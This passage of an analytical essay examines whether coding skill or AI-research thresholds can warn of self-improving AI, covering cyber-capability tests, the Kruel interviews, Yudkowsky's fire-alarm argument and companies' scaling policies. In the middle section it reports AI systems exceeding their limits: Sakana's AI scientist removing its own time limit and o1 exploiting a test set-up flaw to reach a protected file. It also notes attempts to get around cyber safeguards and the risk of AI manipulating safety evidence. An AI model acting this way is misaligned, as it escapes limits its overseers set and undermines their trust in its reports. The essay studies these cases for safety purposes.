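If developers could train a model to program well without also teaching it to hack, coding ability would be a much poorer sign of this danger. Anthropic has tried something like this. ITPro quotes the company as saying it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* describes a large improvement in programming, while thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* summarises the model's cyber ability as similar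 to that of Opus 4.6. In at least one release, then, coding improved greatly while cyber ability stayed about the same. Determining how much Anthropic's efforts contributed would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without them.

Opus 5's test results suggest that some parts of hacking are easier to separate from coding skill than others. Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, but in a test on open-source software it found flaws in 79.4 per cent of the targets, about as many as Claude Mythos 5 (80 per cent) and twice as many as Opus 4.8 (38.5 per cent). But it gained the most serious kind of control over only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In a test on Firefox flaws, it wrote full exploits in 131 of 250 attempts, while Mythos 5 did so in 221.

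One would expect this if finding flaws mostly takes an understanding of code and exploiting them takes further skill. Developers may be able to keep a model from writing exploits, which most programmers never need to do, but a model that could not find flaws would be a poor debugger. Blocking exploit writing also might not protect a weak network. Opus 5 did about as well as the Mythos models on The Last Ones, where the weaknesses include outdated software and reused passwords, so an attacker may not need sophisticated exploits.

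Companies can instead leave the skill in the model and restrict who uses it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as one model with different safeguards. Fable is available for general use, but its safeguards block some security tasks. Anthropic lets all Opus 5 users look for flaws in source code but blocks searches in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version. This is a sensible compromise, but much important software has public source code, which attackers can also read.

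The restrictions are also imperfect. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, if one attempt fails, similar ones probably will too, and OpenAI has other safeguards that may catch requests the model fails to refuse.

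Stricter safeguards also interfere with ordinary programming. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they may slow or stop legitimate tasks, even some unrelated to cybersecurity, because the company cannot always distinguish these from the tasks it means to block. Restricting customers also does not stop a model from acting without permission inside the company that built it, where it may have access to valuable systems before any customer has used it.

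## Whether the threshold works as a warning

An ability can serve as a warning only if people recognise it when it arrives and still have time to act. AI learned to write useful code well before it could do the rest of a researcher's job, but the skill came gradually. By the middle of 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and the company's staff still disagreed about whether the code was as good as their own.

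### Kruel's search for a milestone

From 2011 to 2013 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor, emailed AI researchers lists of questions about the risks of their work. In the early lists he asked what milestone would make them expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Hector Levesque, who studies how machines can represent knowledge, named reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought the field would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it saw and apply its understanding of one game to another. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, saw no single milestone, because human intelligence involves so many abilities. Michael Littman, who works on machine learning, expected the last milestones to seem minor.

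None of these four named programming. Levesque's answer comes closest to a usable warning, since anyone can give a machine a children's reading test. But by about 2023 language models could answer questions about a story at least as well as most ten-year-olds, and researchers at the time did not agree that human-level AI was five years away.

If Littman was right, people could miss the last step even while watching for it. Suppose an AI can do every part of AI research except notice when an experiment has gone wrong, so a person has to check every experiment. An update that fixes this might raise the AI's score on a general test by only one point, but the AI could then do the research without people.

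Kruel's readers thought the phrase "human-level" led researchers to picture a humanlike robot and criticise that. One reader proposed replacing it with human-level competence at improving its own source code, combined with a structure that allows general intelligence. This is close to the idea that the danger begins when a system programs better than its builders. Another reader asked whether "human-level" meant the level of the average person, the average professional programmer or the best programmer. The choice moves the threshold by many years, because AI passed the average person's level long ago, as most people cannot program at all, but may not yet have passed the best programmer's.

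Another objection was that few AI researchers treated improving source code as a benchmark, so their answers would be guesses about something they had never considered. The reader who raised it preferred Nilsson's own standard, an AI that can do about 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people. Nilsson gave this an even chance by 2050. Someone soon objected that the jobs counted could include ones as simple as holding a door open.

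Kruel eventually asked about AI that is roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces his last set of questions, in which he no longer asks for a milestone.

### Why nobody hears a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no event would make everyone realise at once that AGI was close. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but people leave when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it too, so they won't look foolish for leaving. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Students reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, and 10 per cent of the time when they were with two people whom the experimenters had told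 to ignore it.

Yudkowsky also argued that experts are often surprised by developments in their own field. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. At a conference in 2017, Yudkowsky asked a panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist named high scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence. Scores rose unexpectedly a few months later, though not to the level the panellist had ruled out. He argued that people who felt sure AGI was decades away could not say what would happen before it. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that those who wait for certainty will not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

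The examples are selective, because forecasts have also predicted advances too early. In a MetaFilter discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one commenter objected that people had been saying AI was ten years away since before the commenter was born. Good's guess of 1978 was an early case. But a history of false alarms strengthens Yudkowsky's social argument, since it gives people another reason to fear looking foolish.

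The AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested watching for "canaries", abilities that AI has to reach well before it becomes dangerous. The name comes from the birds miners used to detect gas. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, points out that this works only if there is ample time between these abilities appearing and AGI arriving. Programming is a doubtful canary because, if programming skill drives AI progress, less time will be left after it appears than past progress suggests.

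### Feats that stop being frightening

A feat that people had agreed to fear may not frighten them when it happens. In Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander recalled what people around 2010 would have called signs of a dangerous AI: lying to its users, doing things its makers did not want, editing its own code to gain power, or hacking its way out of a test. He wrote that AI had done all of these by 2024, and that each case had turned out to be boring.

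One example was an "AI scientist" built by the Japanese company Sakana. It proposed changes to a program, tested them and wrote up the results. Its coding tool showed a language model an error message and asked for a fix. When the error was that time had run out, the model edited the AI scientist's code to remove the time limit. In the other example, OpenAI asked its model o1, codenamed Strawberry, to break into a protected file. The testers had set up the environment wrongly, so the file was out of reach. The model found another mistake in the set-up and used it to start a new environment that contained the file.

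Alexander compared this with the history of tests for intelligence. People said that a machine would have to be intelligent to play chess well or hold a conversation, then changed their minds once they saw how machines did it. He suspected that intelligence always looks like search, statistics or pattern matching to anyone who understands it in detail. He could not say that people were wrong to be unimpressed by each feat, but he thought their reaction made it "hard to draw a red line".

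Some of these feats were poor signs. In 2001 Yudkowsky had already refused to count an AI editing its own code as the start of a takeoff. Sakana's program shows why, because removing the time limit did not make it better at research. But somebody will probably find a dull explanation for a real warning too. For example, an AI that designs a much better training method will do it by trying many changes and keeping the ones that work.

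Alexander also suggested that nothing will seem scary once a real AI has done it. Events in 2026 count against this. The Indian Express reports that Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in response to several break-ins by AI agents, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. The break-ins alarmed many of the people who build AI, but they did not produce the shared alarm that Yudkowsky thought impossible.

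### Thresholds fixed in advance

One reply to both arguments is for people to agree in writing beforehand on what they will measure, what result will count as an alarm and what they will do when they see it. Nobody can then dismiss the result as a trick, and nobody has to be the first to look foolish. Karnofsky argued for such rules in the report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, as a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls. Several AI companies adopted rules of this kind, so it is possible to see how well they work.

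Anthropic has greatly changed what its Responsible Scaling Policy measures, according to the version history it publishes (Anthropic, 2026). In the policy's first year, its tests of autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 the company separated two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up progress.

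On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold. But it said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every leading model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it had reached the threshold. This was a sensible response to an unclear warning, because writing a report is far less disruptive than a pause.

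Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no entry-level threshold for AI research. It has one threshold for AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage and another for automated AI research, which Anthropic can meet in two ways.

One way to reach the company's threshold is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This is close to Tallinn's broad definition of programming, with the company's whole research staff as the standard. It would be a very late warning, because a company that could run its research without researchers would already be at or near the point where improvement sustains itself.

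The other way is for the pace of AI progress to double. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that AI is responsible for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

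In the policy's example of doubling, a company in a normal year uses three times as much computing power as the year before and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years are worth 9 × 9, or 81 times, so a company that has doubled its pace achieves an 81-fold increase in one year. This is much harder than doubling what researchers get done, because a shortage of computing power or good ideas may limit progress.

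OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also set thresholds for both ability and pace. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reached the Critical level for self-improvement if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it let OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI called the ability test a leading indicator and the pace test a lagging one. A model reached the level below, High, if its effect was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 set one threshold for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at comparable cost.

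None of these thresholds is a level of coding skill. OpenAI's High level comes closest, but it describes a model's effect on the researchers who use it. The companies had good reason to move away from coding, since a high score on a coding test is weak evidence of how fast research will go. In doing so, however, they gave up a test that outsiders could repeat. Anthropic's rule defines what result counts as crossing a threshold, but the company admits that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has done so.

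### Who decides, and what has to follow

All three companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. At Anthropic, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. If their main reason for going ahead is that other developers' AI is just as risky, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

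If a risk report on a model that crosses the AI research threshold leaves out information readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must obtain a published outside review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete version of the report and may criticise it publicly, provided they reveal no confidential details. This is a real check, but it starts only after Anthropic has decided that the model crossed the threshold.

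Those judging the systems may also depend on them. The policy warns that AI might by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of sabotage risk.

Anthropic used to promise a much stronger response. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched each level of ability with safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model that reached the threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this pledge. One executive said that unilateral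 commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment and had said that people should hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also accuses the company of abandoning many of its promises.

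Anthropic makes a serious argument that if one careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Tallinn had described this competitive pressure in 2011, and it was foreseeable when Anthropic made the pledge. The pressure also grows as AI becomes more powerful, so a promise that can be abandoned when competitors continue is most likely to fail just when it is supposed to take effect.

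The current policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then hold back development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in other cases. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is close.

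Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical work on its models, attempt ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly and publish its findings. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them alone. OpenAI's 2025 framework was firmer on paper, since it called for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. But a model would reach that level only if progress ran at five times the 2024 pace, which would fit two years of progress into less than five months. Google DeepMind's framework recommended stronger security against model theft.

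### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic reached its own threshold in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the announcement through three versions of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

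Outsiders had earlier raised the possibility that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read her colleagues' findings on the pace of progress and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

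In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. At that pace, two years of progress would take about six days longer than one year, a tiny gap compared with the uncertainty in METR's later estimate of the pace. Even with a written threshold, people still had to choose the normal rate, decide how much of the change AI had caused and judge whether it would last.

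The threshold did not work as a shared warning either. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company was considering changing its policy to keep development under human control. It did not expect that Claude could safely design new models without meaningful human oversight.

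Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, published just before Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company had activated part of the policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, condemned the company in response for pursuing recursive self-improvement. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about uncontrollable systems in public while telling potential investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage. If he is right, the company could be biased toward declaring the threshold met late, to avoid restrictions, or early, to impress investors.

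One of the planned safeguards was in place before the threshold was met in November. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, a goal it had set in February with a deadline of January 2027. The work is useful, but meeting the threshold did not cause it. A threshold is a trigger only if meeting it leads the company to do something it would not otherwise have done, and so far there is little public evidence of that.

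In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive proposed laws that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", though he still thought stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable. A law could solve the problem of competition, at least within one country, because every company would have to obey the same limit. But the limit would be harder to obey than one on a road, because a company may need months to find out how fast its research is going.

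### Early measures and late ones

Suppose a laboratory's models normally gain one point a month on some index of ability, and the pace doubles on 1 January. A reading can be off by three points. At the end of March the score has risen by six points instead of three, which could still be an error. By the end of June it has risen by 12 instead of six, and the laboratory can be fairly sure that the pace has increased. But its models have by then made a year's normal progress in six months, and those in training will be more capable still. By contrast, the counter in Yudkowsky's controlled ascent updated after every improvement.

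Anthropic tries to avoid this delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This can bring the warning forward by months, but outsiders cannot check the expectation. METR said that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing forecasts for future models, and the company did not specify in the filing which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Even with this rule, the announcement came nearly four months after the date by which METR thought the company might have crossed the threshold, enough time for almost eight months of normal progress at twice the usual pace.

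A threshold based on ability can be met much earlier than one based on pace. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, in the middle of the two-to-eight-hour range in Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic released the model in November 2025, so treating that horizon as a warning would have given people a year to prepare before Anthropic declared the pace threshold met.

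But it would have been hard to tell at the time that crossing the threshold was a real warning. Anthropic was later fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025. Compilers and chess programs had also beaten people at tasks that once seemed to require intelligence, and no intelligence explosion followed. A measure of ability gives an early warning because other obstacles remain between the ability and the danger, and any of those obstacles might prevent the danger.

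How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much each one disrupts the laboratory's work. Suppose three out of four early alarms are false. If every alarm leads to a week of outside inspection, the laboratory spends four weeks on inspections for each real alarm. If every alarm leads to a six-month pause, it spends two years paused. It therefore makes sense for an early measure, such as coding skill, to trigger light precautions, and for a later one, such as a doubled pace, to trigger more disruptive ones. Anthropic says in its current policy that it "may be sensible" to add thresholds for AI research that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. The entry-level threshold that it removed in February 2026 could have been one of them.
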